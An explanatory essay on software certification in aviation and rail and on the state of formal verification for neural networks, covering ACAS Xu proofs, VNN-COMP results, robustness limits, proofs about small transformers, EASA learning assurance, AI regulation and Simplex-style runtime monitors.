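In 2013 Moy and Ledinot wrote that there had been "no fatalities attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements" since DO-178B appeared in 1992. This still seems to be true of airliners in 2026, but it covers only deaths caused by code that departed from its requirements. It excludes the 737 MAX deaths, because the requirements were wrong, and the injuries on Qantas Flight 72 and the JetBlue flight.

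Rushby claimed more broadly in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. After the 737 MAX, that claim holds only if "software error" excludes errors in requirements. New faults continue to appear. In September 2026, CBS News reported (*FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*) that the MAX's automated flight guidance could disengage in rare circumstances during an aborted landing.

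Most software verification misses errors in requirements because it checks the software against those requirements. Testers derive expected results from the requirements, and engineers translate the same requirements into the contracts they prove. A program that correctly implements a wrong requirement therefore passes both the tests and the proof. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that errors in systems already in service tend to be in requirements, not code. Rushby goes further and writes that essentially all flight software failures came from requirements and none from programming. He relied on incident reports and anecdotal evidence because companies don't publish their internal data. If Daniels's guess about the A320 is right, the A320 case may be an exception, since regulators have long required protection against flipped bits.

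He suspects that many of these errors arise when the engineers who analyse the aircraft's safety hand over to the software team. The safety engineers might require that the fuel system keep the aircraft balanced and the engines supplied. The software team works from detailed instructions about when to pump fuel between tanks, and can implement them perfectly even if following them sometimes starves an engine.

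The record since 1992 is the result of the whole certification process, including reviews, tests and the checks on each company's work. Most of the software was tested conventionally, and only a little was proved. Because there have been no such deaths with either kind, the record can't show which method is safer.

A record without fatal software failures is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If one type of aircraft flies 28 million hours without such a failure, the formula used earlier for testing gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 9 million hours. The target for each catastrophic failure condition is one per billion hours.

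### Why does the process work?

Rushby concludes that certification under DO-178B seems to work well, but that it is "not known exactly how well it works, nor why". The standard has 66 objectives for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 65 for level B, whose failure could be hazardous. Some objectives also require more independent checking at level A. But a catastrophic failure must be about 100 times rarer than a hazardous one, and it isn't obvious why slightly more evidence of correctness should make failures so much rarer.

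He suggests an answer based on the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. A program can be correct without being perfect, because correctness depends on the written requirements and perfection on what they should have been. Perfect software can't fail, so

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Regulators of nuclear protection systems set the first factor, the probability that the software is imperfect, to 1. Testers must then show that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, as at Sizewell B. If regulators accepted that careful development reduced this probability to 0.1, testers would only have to show that the software fails less than once in 100 demands, and about 300 demands without a failure would be enough instead of 3,000.

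Aviation assumes the opposite, that imperfect software will certainly fail. The second factor is then 1, so certification would have to leave no more than a one-in-a-billion chance that the software is imperfect. Rushby doesn't believe it achieves that. He estimates from known incidents that recent software fails about once in 10 million hours. Aircraft also go through a huge amount of testing as complete systems, which developers don't count towards DO-178B. Rushby thinks this testing may reduce the second factor to one in 1,000, which would make the chance of imperfection about one in 10,000. The estimates are rough, and Rushby admits that his sketch simplifies the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour. But they suggest that much of the safety may come from tests that the standard doesn't credit. A company that replaced those tests with proofs could lose protection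 without realising it.

Other causes may lie outside the standard. Investigators study every accident, and the industry changes its rules in response. New generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years and resemble the previous ones. A few experienced companies build most of the systems, and Airbus and Boeing work closely with their suppliers. Rushby worried that outsourcing to less experienced companies was weakening some of these protections. If so, following DO-178 exactly might give worse results in future, or in an industry without the same practices.

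Rushby proposes using formal methods earlier, to analyse the safety requirements of whole systems. He also recommends runtime monitors, simple components that watch a complex one in operation and switch to a safe fallback when it is about to break a limit. Monitors are small enough that engineers can realistically prove them correct. If the complex system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and there is one chance in 1,000 that the monitor is imperfect, then under his model the two together fail dangerously no more than about once in 10 million hours.

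A monitor can raise a false alarm and shut down a system that is working properly, so an aircraft needs a backup that can take over. The monitor also needs reliable data. On Qantas Flight 72, a monitor that relied only on the faulty unit would have received data indicating an imminent stall and allowed the dive.

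## Why are neural networks harder to prove correct?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this for several layers. A training procedure sets the weights by starting with random values and adjusting them until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples.

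In Airbus's unit proofs, every function had a low-level requirement, but a weight of 0.37 in a network's third layer has none. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that traceability and formal analysis therefore don't directly apply to networks, and that in practice developers often only measure how well a network does on examples it hasn't seen. The lack of requirements also prevents engineers from dividing up a proof. On Line 14, they could prove each module separately because they had designed it and knew what it was for, whereas they usually have to prove a property of a whole network at once.

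How far an AI system meets the five technical conditions depends on its size and its task. The ratings here are judgements.

| Condition | Small network with a fixed task | Large general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded inputs | Yes for a few sensor readings, only nominally for camera images | No |
| Exact properties | Yes for geometry or physics, no for recognising objects | Only a few narrow ones |
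| Restricted code | Simple operations, but no parts with a known purpose | Harder arithmetic and far more weights |
| Stable requirements | Usually, and tools can rerun the proofs | No |
| Specialised tools and trained staff | Yes, and improving quickly | Research prototypes |

### From two units to 300

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so relu(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them:

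y = relu(x − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x), with x between 0 and 1.

Suppose the specification is that y must never exceed 0.6. With intervals, as in Astrée's simplest analysis, x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The second unit has the same bounds, so the tool computes a range of 0 to 1 for the sum and raises a false alarm.

Splitting the problem at x = 0.5 removes it. If x is at most 0.5, the first unit gives zero and the second gives 0.5 − x. If x is larger, the first unit gives x − 0.5 and the second gives zero. In both cases y is between 0 and 0.5, which is the true range.

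Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can't occur, but a verification tool has to determine which ones.

Modern tools avoid much of the splitting by replacing each unit with straight lines. When z is between −0.5 and 0.5, relu(z) is never above the line 0.5z + 0.25, which joins its two end points. Putting x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x into that formula gives

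relu(x − 0.5) ≤ 0.5x and relu(0.5 − x) ≤ 0.5 − 0.5x.

Adding the two gives y ≤ 0.5. The x cancels because the lines, unlike the intervals, record that one unit rises as the other falls. In a deep network the lines are often too loose, so the tool splits a few units into cases and draws tighter lines for each case.

Checking even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The code is otherwise easy to analyse, because it has no pointers and every run performs the same sequence of operations.

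### Collision advice from 45 networks

The ACAS Xu system tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified avionics hardware. As an alternative, they trained 45 small networks that total less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of an early prototype.

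Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The lowest-scoring option becomes the advice.

Earlier tests of the collision-avoidance system covered 1.5 million simulated encounters but couldn't rule out bad advice between the tested points. Katz and colleagues built a solver that treats the network as a set of linear equations. It lets some units temporarily break the ReLU rule while searching for a solution, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

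"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" describes checking ten properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. The proof took more than five hours. Another was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the rest.

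Under Property 8, if the aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report no conflict. This property turned out to be false. After 11 hours and about 117,000 splits, the solver found an input for which the network gave different advice from the original table. Simulations had already shown such a discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

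Thirty-five networks violated another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property may have been wrong from the start, or someone may have relaxed it to fit the networks. It is hard to tell which without a requirement that predates the training.

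ACAS Xu had bounded inputs and exact properties because its task is geometric. But none of the ten properties guarantees that the aircraft won't collide, which depends on how both of them move after the advice. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) cites a 2022 paper whose title calls the early prototype "unsafe". That paper is about closed-loop verification, which analyses the networks together with the aircraft's movements.

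### What the tools can prove now

Researchers have compared their verification tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool settles the problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

The ACAS Xu networks are now among the easier problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The time limit was just under two minutes, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of them.

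Across the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It had also won the year before, when it settled 2,575, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The set of problems changed in between, so the two totals don't measure progress. These are some of its results from 2026:

| Task | Number of weights | Property | Settled | Proved |
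|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in range | 62 of 62 | 45 |
| Steering an aircraft on a taxiway | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simple formula | 60 of 60 | 59 |
| Sorting small photos into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 160 of 200 | 127 |
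| Sorting larger photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Sorting small photos with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Reading traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 36 of 45 | 0 |

The difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The tool settled every problem for a network with 138 million weights, but only 62% of those for transformers with about 70,000 weights. Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, multiply variables together, which the model checkers at Airbus also couldn't handle. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because the transformer problems excluded any that a simpler method could prove.

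The transformer problems excluded photos with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly answered "proved" every time would rarely be caught. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, 77 more than the winner. But ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track, so its perfect score here is weak evidence that its proofs are correct.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Even α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require a proof that can be checked separately, the approach that NASA's study of tool qualification considered for a model checker.

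Rounding causes another problem, because most tools assume exact arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. The 2026 organisers addressed this by specifying which software runs the network. An aircraft manufacturer would have to prove the property for the particular computer on board.

Good tools are becoming much easier to build. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems in the main track without an incorrect answer. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Industrial use of the B method, by contrast, needed a four-year programme to improve its tools.

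### Landing by camera

Several research groups are working on networks that help an aircraft land by finding the runway in a camera image. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes work by Kouvaros and colleagues, who applied formal verification to networks that locate key points in the image, which other software can use to calculate the aircraft's position. The proofs cover robustness, meaning that the output stays nearly the same when the image changes slightly. They don't establish that the network locates the points correctly in the original image.

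The taxiway problems in VNN-COMP avoid this difficulty by using a second network. The network that steers the aircraft reads a camera image, and the researchers placed another network in front of it that generates this image from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network therefore has four bounded inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the aircraft's true position is available to the verification tool. The result holds only for images the generator can produce, so the proof doesn't cover puddles on the taxiway if the generator never draws them.

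### What is a pedestrian?

For a network that detects pedestrians, the obvious specification is "if the image shows a pedestrian, the output is `PEDESTRIAN`". The output condition is exact, but the input condition would have to define, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, people carrying a sofa and people half hidden behind a van. Nobody can write that formula, and if someone could, it would detect pedestrians itself and there would be no need to train a network.

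Researchers therefore mostly prove local robustness. They take one photo that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount, such as 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. This property can be stated exactly without defining what a pedestrian is.

A set of problems called safeNLP applies the same idea to language. Its designers wanted to address chatbots that give harmful medical advice or don't admit to being machines. They took sentences from two collections and made variants of each by changing letters and words or having a language model rephrase it. Another model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers. The designers then drew the smallest box around each sentence's variants and required a small network to give every point in the box the same label.

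The winning tool settled all 1,080 boxes, proving the property for 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. The property doesn't define harmful advice, so people had to decide which class each original sentence belonged to. Each proof only extends that decision to the box around the sentence. A rephrasing that nobody thought of may fall outside the box. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be false alarms, because a box can contain points that don't correspond to any sentence.

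### Are robustness proofs useful?

One reason to seek proofs about neural networks is that attackers can often make a network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Testing can reveal such images but can't show that none exist. A small colour photo in the transformer problems contains 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² versions, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, and a proof covers them all. Some competition problems are designed to contain counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

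Engineers can check a neural network for robustness, just as they can use Astrée to check a program for run-time errors, without specifying what the software is for. A failure of either check is usually worth knowing about.

Critics can reply that all those versions look like the same photo. A self-driving car is more likely to fail because of fog, low sun or an unusual vehicle than because each pixel is one step too bright. Even proofs about physical changes can be narrow. In one set of problems, a network must recognise an object after the camera moves, but some of the movements are only a hundredth of a millimetre.

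A network can also be robust but wrong, for example if it labels a pedestrian as a lamp post and keeps doing so after every small change. Researchers therefore report how often a network is both right and provably robust. For one image classifier in the 2026 competition, which sorts photos into ten classes, the figure was 66% for changes of up to 2/255. For another network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, it was 35%. The second network's accuracy on unchanged photos was also lower, at 57% compared with 84% for the first.

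Astrée's proofs cover every input in the stated ranges, whereas a local robustness proof covers only inputs very close to the photos somebody chose. The next photo from the camera will almost certainly not be close enough to any of them to be covered. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness for all inputs by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks.

Robustness proofs are useful against deliberate tampering and for sensors whose errors have a known size. They are poor evidence that a network recognises pedestrians. Proofs about collision advice or the life of an aircraft part are more valuable, because they prove properties about what the output should be.

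### Proofs about language models

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by today's standards, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that checking every sequence is infeasible even at modest lengths, so a proof is practical only if the set of inputs has a structure that a tool can exploit.

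In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead looked for structure inside the model, using mechanistic interpretability to try to work out what algorithm a trained network uses. They trained very small transformers, with about 8,300 weights each, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so they could run each model on all of them and establish its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

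The researchers then looked for shorter proofs. A transformer uses attention to determine how much each token influences the output. In these models, raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly mattered. The model then copied the number that received the most attention, which was normally the largest. A proof could therefore concentrate on sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and use them to bound the rest. This took about four million times less computation and proved an average accuracy of at least 95%.

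Even shorter proofs gave much weaker results, around 70% or less. The explanation of how the model works is only approximate, and a proof has to assume that all the unexplained parts combine to cause a mistake. Suppose 100 parts each add an error of plus or minus 1. If the errors are random, the total is typically about 10, but the proof must allow for 100. In a model with many layers, these worst cases compound until the proof guarantees nothing.

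Researchers have since extended the method to addition with wrap-around, as on a clock, and to related algebraic tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says that the main obstacle to applying it to larger models has been the need to write these proofs by hand.

Proofs about language models are narrower still. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether the next token predicted by the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. For changes up to one particular size, the method certified 54% of the samples. A larger safety margin, which eliminated the wrong certificates found in testing, reduced this to 40%. Because the researchers chose the margin by experiment, the result is closer to strong test evidence than to a proof.

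Changes that small are probably not enough to turn a word into its synonym. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and found that GPT-2's next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases. The claim that such replacements never change the prediction is therefore false and cannot be proved. It is also unclear whether it should be true, since a different word can reasonably lead to a different continuation.

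Researchers often explain a model by studying a simpler stand-in for part of a layer. Ladner and Althoff's guarantees cover these explanations, limiting how far the stand-in can differ from the original for one sentence and its synonyms. They checked each layer of GPT-2 separately because current tools can't handle the whole model at once.

Some results do cover a large set of texts. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) developed an algorithm that can prove that no text a user adds after a particular passage, up to a given length, will affect the output. They tested it on a single-layer transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers to check exact claims about small circuits inside transformers, and states that verifying whole language models is outside its scope.

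None of this work comes close to proving that a model like those now in public use will never give harmful advice. The models in these proofs are far smaller, and the properties proved concern stability, arithmetic or internal structure.

### Open inputs, new versions and tools

Limiting the length of the text makes a language model's possible inputs finite, but it doesn't help a proof the way a numeric range does. When the input to a flight control program is an airspeed between 0 and 400, the range helps because similar speeds should have similar effects. Prompts lack this property, since two that differ only by the word "not" can call for opposite answers.

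New versions are a smaller problem for small networks. Retraining can change every weight, so the old proof no longer applies, but a tool can check the ACAS Xu networks again in minutes. Rockwell Collins's "regression proof" similarly kept up with daily design changes. Proofs that depend on understanding the model are harder to maintain, because someone has to confirm that the explanation still fits. Gross and colleagues' proofs worked on 151 models trained from different random starting points, which suggests that some of the effort can carry over when the task and design stay the same. But developers of general-purpose models often change the training data, design and intended uses together.

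Many of these models can also use tools, for example to run commands, search the web or send email. A command that empties a folder is harmless if the folder contains temporary files and disastrous if it contains the only copy of a hospital's records. A specification of safe actions would therefore have to describe the state of the computer as well as the model's output.

Engineers verifying Airbus's cockpit software could replace the operating system with simplified stand-ins based on its specification. A web page or an email from a stranger has no specification, so its stand-in would have to allow any text. That text then becomes part of the model's next input, and someone may have written it to make the model misbehave.

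## What do aviation and rail regulators ask of AI?

Aviation authorities are still drafting their rules for neural networks. The drafts call for evidence about the training data, the training process and the trained network's performance. Rail authorities have published much less, and no regulator in either industry asks developers to prove that a neural network is correct.

### Three checks that stop working

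SAE International, which publishes aerospace standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee began with a gap analysis, published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why developers can't rely on the existing standards. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for the FAA, explains that a machine produces the low-level design of a neural network, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the system is for.

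Under DO-178C, developers trace source code to low-level requirements. The code that runs one layer of a network is easy to trace:

```
for each unit in the layer:
    sum := bias
    for each input i:
        sum := sum + weight(i) * input(i)
    output := max(0, sum)
```

An engineer could write a contract for the code that runs the network and prove that the code meets it. But the code would be the same whether the network detected runways or cats, because the difference is in the weights, which no requirement covers.

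Structural coverage is far too easy to achieve with a neural network. A single image runs every statement, and it will normally satisfy even the level A rule because some sums will be positive and others negative. A network with random weights would reach the same coverage before any training.

Checking for extraneous code doesn't work for neural networks either. A reviewer looks for code that doesn't trace to any requirement, and by that rule every weight is extraneous. But a network can still learn unintended behaviour. If every training photo of a runway shows the same lens smudge, the network may learn to identify runways by the smudge.

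EASA's concept paper of March 2024 keeps the ordinary software rules for the code that runs the network. For the trained model, it replaces the three checks roughly as follows:

| Check under DO-178C | Nearest equivalent for a trained network |
|---|---|
| Trace code to low-level requirements | Trace the training data to their sources and to the conditions the network must handle |
| Measure structural coverage | Measure how well the test data cover those conditions |
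| Find extraneous code | Test with unfamiliar and hostile inputs, and try to explain how the network reaches its results |

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls the new process learning assurance. It would apply, for example, to a network that finds the runway in a camera image to help a pilot check the approach.

Developers start by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network must work. For the runway network, these might include distance, angle of approach, time of day, weather and camera blur, with a range for each. Specialists check whether the list is complete. The finished system must also monitor whether it is still inside the domain and detect inputs unlike those it was trained for.

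This is EASA's version of bounded inputs, but the bounds describe conditions in the world rather than the numbers the network reads. A range of 0 to 400 fully defines the allowed values of an airspeed input, while "daylight, light rain, 3 km from the runway" leaves nearly everything in the image unspecified. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background.

Developers then collect images from the whole domain, label them, and keep a record of each one's source. They need three separate sets: a training set to adjust the weights, a validation set to compare versions, and a test set to judge the result. In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any images with the other two. The data must also be representative. If 20% of approaches happen at night but only 2% of images show darkness, a simple statistical test will reveal the mismatch.

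Labels serve some of the same purposes as requirements in ordinary software and, like requirements, can be wrong. If the people labelling images consistently mistake a taxiway for a runway, a network that learns their mistake will pass a test that uses the same labels.

Before training, developers record the network's design, the learning algorithm, how they choose the starting weights and what performance they expect. They must show that repeating the training gives similar results. The weights then stay fixed, because EASA doesn't yet accept systems that go on learning in service.

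EASA also asks for a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than in training. Its concept paper gives a formula from statistical learning theory:

gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how complicated a pattern this type of network can fit. Suppose d is 13,000, about the number of weights in one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, though the true value may well be higher. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is below 0.26. A network that was wrong 1% of the time in training could therefore be wrong up to 27% of the time in service. Lowering that limit on the gap to 0.01 would take about 1.6 billion examples.

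EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose to be useful for neural networks. Developers can instead get a limit that doesn't depend on d by using a large test set. As with the Sizewell B software, about 3,000 independent tests without an error would support the claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, if the test images resemble those the network will see in service.

Developers verify the trained network by measuring its performance on the test set and checking whether it meets each requirement. They examine whether small disturbances such as sensor noise change its output, and how well it performs in fog, in snow, in unfamiliar scenes and on inputs designed to cause errors. If the network fails and they retrain it in response, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

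They must also evaluate the network for every pair of parameters in the domain. Ten parameters with four settings each give 1,048,576 combinations but only 720 pairs of settings, and a few dozen well-chosen cases can include every pair. Measuring performance reliably takes many images for each pair. Most combinations still go untested, as they do under the coverage rule for level A software.

Finally, developers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, check that the conversion hasn't changed its behaviour and repeat the main tests there.

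### Where proof comes in

EASA mentions formal methods at two points in this process. It calls them promising for evaluating robustness but limited, "in the current state of research", to local evaluations, which cover small changes around particular inputs. It also suggests using solvers to search for inputs that fool the network and adding these to the training data. This helps find errors but does not replace tests.

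The network's conversion to run on the aircraft's computer is better suited to proof, and EASA expects developers to need special methods for it, such as formal ones. Suppose the computer stores each weight to the nearest 1/128, so that no weight changes by more than 1/256. If a unit has 50 inputs between 0 and 1, its sum can't shift by more than 50/256, or about 0.2. A tool can follow such errors through the network and prove a limit on how much the output can change. The proof doesn't need a definition of a runway because it only compares two precisely defined versions of the same network, much as CompCert's proof compares source code with machine code.

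*IPC Project ForMuLA*, by EASA and Collins Aerospace, tried formal methods on a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. It reports that the methods can help to show stability, robustness and some intended behaviours. The estimate was a fairly safe place to begin because maintenance staff use it on the ground. EASA's concept paper suggests ways to meet most of its objectives, but describes them as provisional. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators still give no guidance on which tools and methods to use.

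### Which systems can be approved?

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 AI helps a person decide and act. Level 2 AI can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it. Level 3 AI decides and acts with remote human monitoring or no human involvement. The 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the guidance in June, which explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The comment period closed in August.

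EASA also restricts machine learning according to what happens if the system fails. At first, it will accept only machine learning components that have no parts at software level A or B, the two most critical. If developers train the network without labelled examples, the most critical level allowed is D. These limits rule out a neural network for the kind of flight control software on which Airbus uses proof.

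EASA attributes the limit to a lack of experience and of methods for the hardest objectives. The limit also roughly matches what can be shown by testing. Aviation rules tolerate a failure of the severity linked to level C up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours without a failure. For the most severe failures, it would take three billion failure-free hours.

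The SAE and EUROCAE committee's draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324, sets almost the same limits as EASA's guidance. It covers networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, up to level C on aircraft. For air traffic control software, it would go one level higher than EASA's. The committee's approach is to set performance thresholds and decide how much error is acceptable, rather than to show that a property holds in every case.

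SAE's first ballot on the standard in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a report on reinforcement learning to follow in 2027.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. Its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 and covers assistance and human-AI teaming (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). Comments closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. In the meantime, EASA applies its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions. Airbus similarly had to negotiate credit for unit proof before DO-178C existed, but it could offer a stronger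 kind of evidence than the tests it wanted to drop.

The American approach is similar. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from AI that keeps learning. It favours starting with low-risk uses. The UK's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), also recommends that early systems use fixed models within a defined domain.

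FAA researchers are already studying neural networks above level C. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) applies a scheme called Overarching Properties to a network at level A, the most critical level. Under this scheme, developers argue that they have defined the right behaviour, that the system has that behaviour, and that anything else in it is harmless. For the last point, they consider what extraneous code might do, but they don't have to find it. This is research, though, and the FAA hasn't allowed neural networks at level A.

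### Trains that have to see

Railway standards offer AI developers little guidance. The 2011 edition of EN 50128, the European standard for signalling software, mentioned artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults and advised against it at SIL 1 to 4. It also required traceability at SIL 3 and 4, and a trained network isn't traceable in the usual sense. Its replacement, EN 50716, doesn't appear to contain anything like learning assurance.

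Driverless metros have mostly avoided the problem. Line 14 runs on closed track with doors along the platforms, so its trains don't have to recognise people on the line. A driverless train on an ordinary main line would need another way to watch the track ahead. At 160 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs almost a kilometre to stop. At that distance, a camera with a 30-degree view and 3,840 pixels across shows a person half a metre wide as less than four pixels. Developers therefore add telephoto lenses, radar and laser scanners.

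EU law lets a railway justify the risks of a significant change by following recognised standards, comparing the change with a similar system already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No recognised standard covers obstacle detection by AI. The obvious comparison is with a human driver, but railways have rarely measured how often drivers miss obstacles. An explicit estimate may have to meet the limit of one failure in a billion hours, which applies to technical failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. A railway could argue that missing an obstacle is less serious, since a driver who sees one often can't stop in time either.

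In Germany, a Siemens-led research project called safe.trAIn began in 2022 to work out how to argue that AI-based obstacle detection is safe enough for a driverless regional train. Deutsche Bahn has tested cameras, radar and laser scanners on a Hamburg suburban train. No authority appears to have approved a neural network as the only protection against obstacles on an open main line.

A draft ISO/IEC specification for verifying any kind of AI system includes formal methods only as a complement to testing, as EN 50716 does.

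### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. None of them requires a mathematical proof. These requirements don't apply directly to aircraft and main-line trains, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes rules for aviation (Article 108) and rail (Article 106). EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response. There is no published rail proposal of similar scope. The rail directive that Article 106 amends excludes metros, where driverless trains are most common, so national authorities will probably decide how to treat AI there.

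The Council gave final approval to an amendment in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect in July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. It seems to have kept the indirect treatment of aviation, since EASA (2026) still described it to Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

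### General-purpose AI

No law in force appears to require anything close to a proof before a company releases a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which is one way to do so, much as DO-178C is for airliner software.

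The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mainly requires good management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains one of the code's commitments, which requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the handling of them, and who provides assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report traces these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries. Airbus and RATP had such arrangements too, but they also had a specification to check the software against.

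Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. China comes closer to setting a pass mark. Under a 2024 technical standard for its chatbot rules, companies are to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and have people check that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable.

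Legislators could ask for more tests, or for a written safety argument like those railways must provide. A legal duty to prove a general-purpose model safe would be much harder to apply, because legislators would first have to specify exactly what the model must never do.

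## Can AI systems be built to meet the missing conditions?

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network behaves safely, but engineers may not need to. They can prove correct a small program that limits what the network does, give the network a narrower task, or have AI write ordinary software that comes with a proof. Guaranteed safe AI, a more ambitious proposal, would require a proof about an AI system's effects on the world.

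### A supervisor that can brake

The usual design for a runtime monitor is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. The untrusted controller can also be a neural network.

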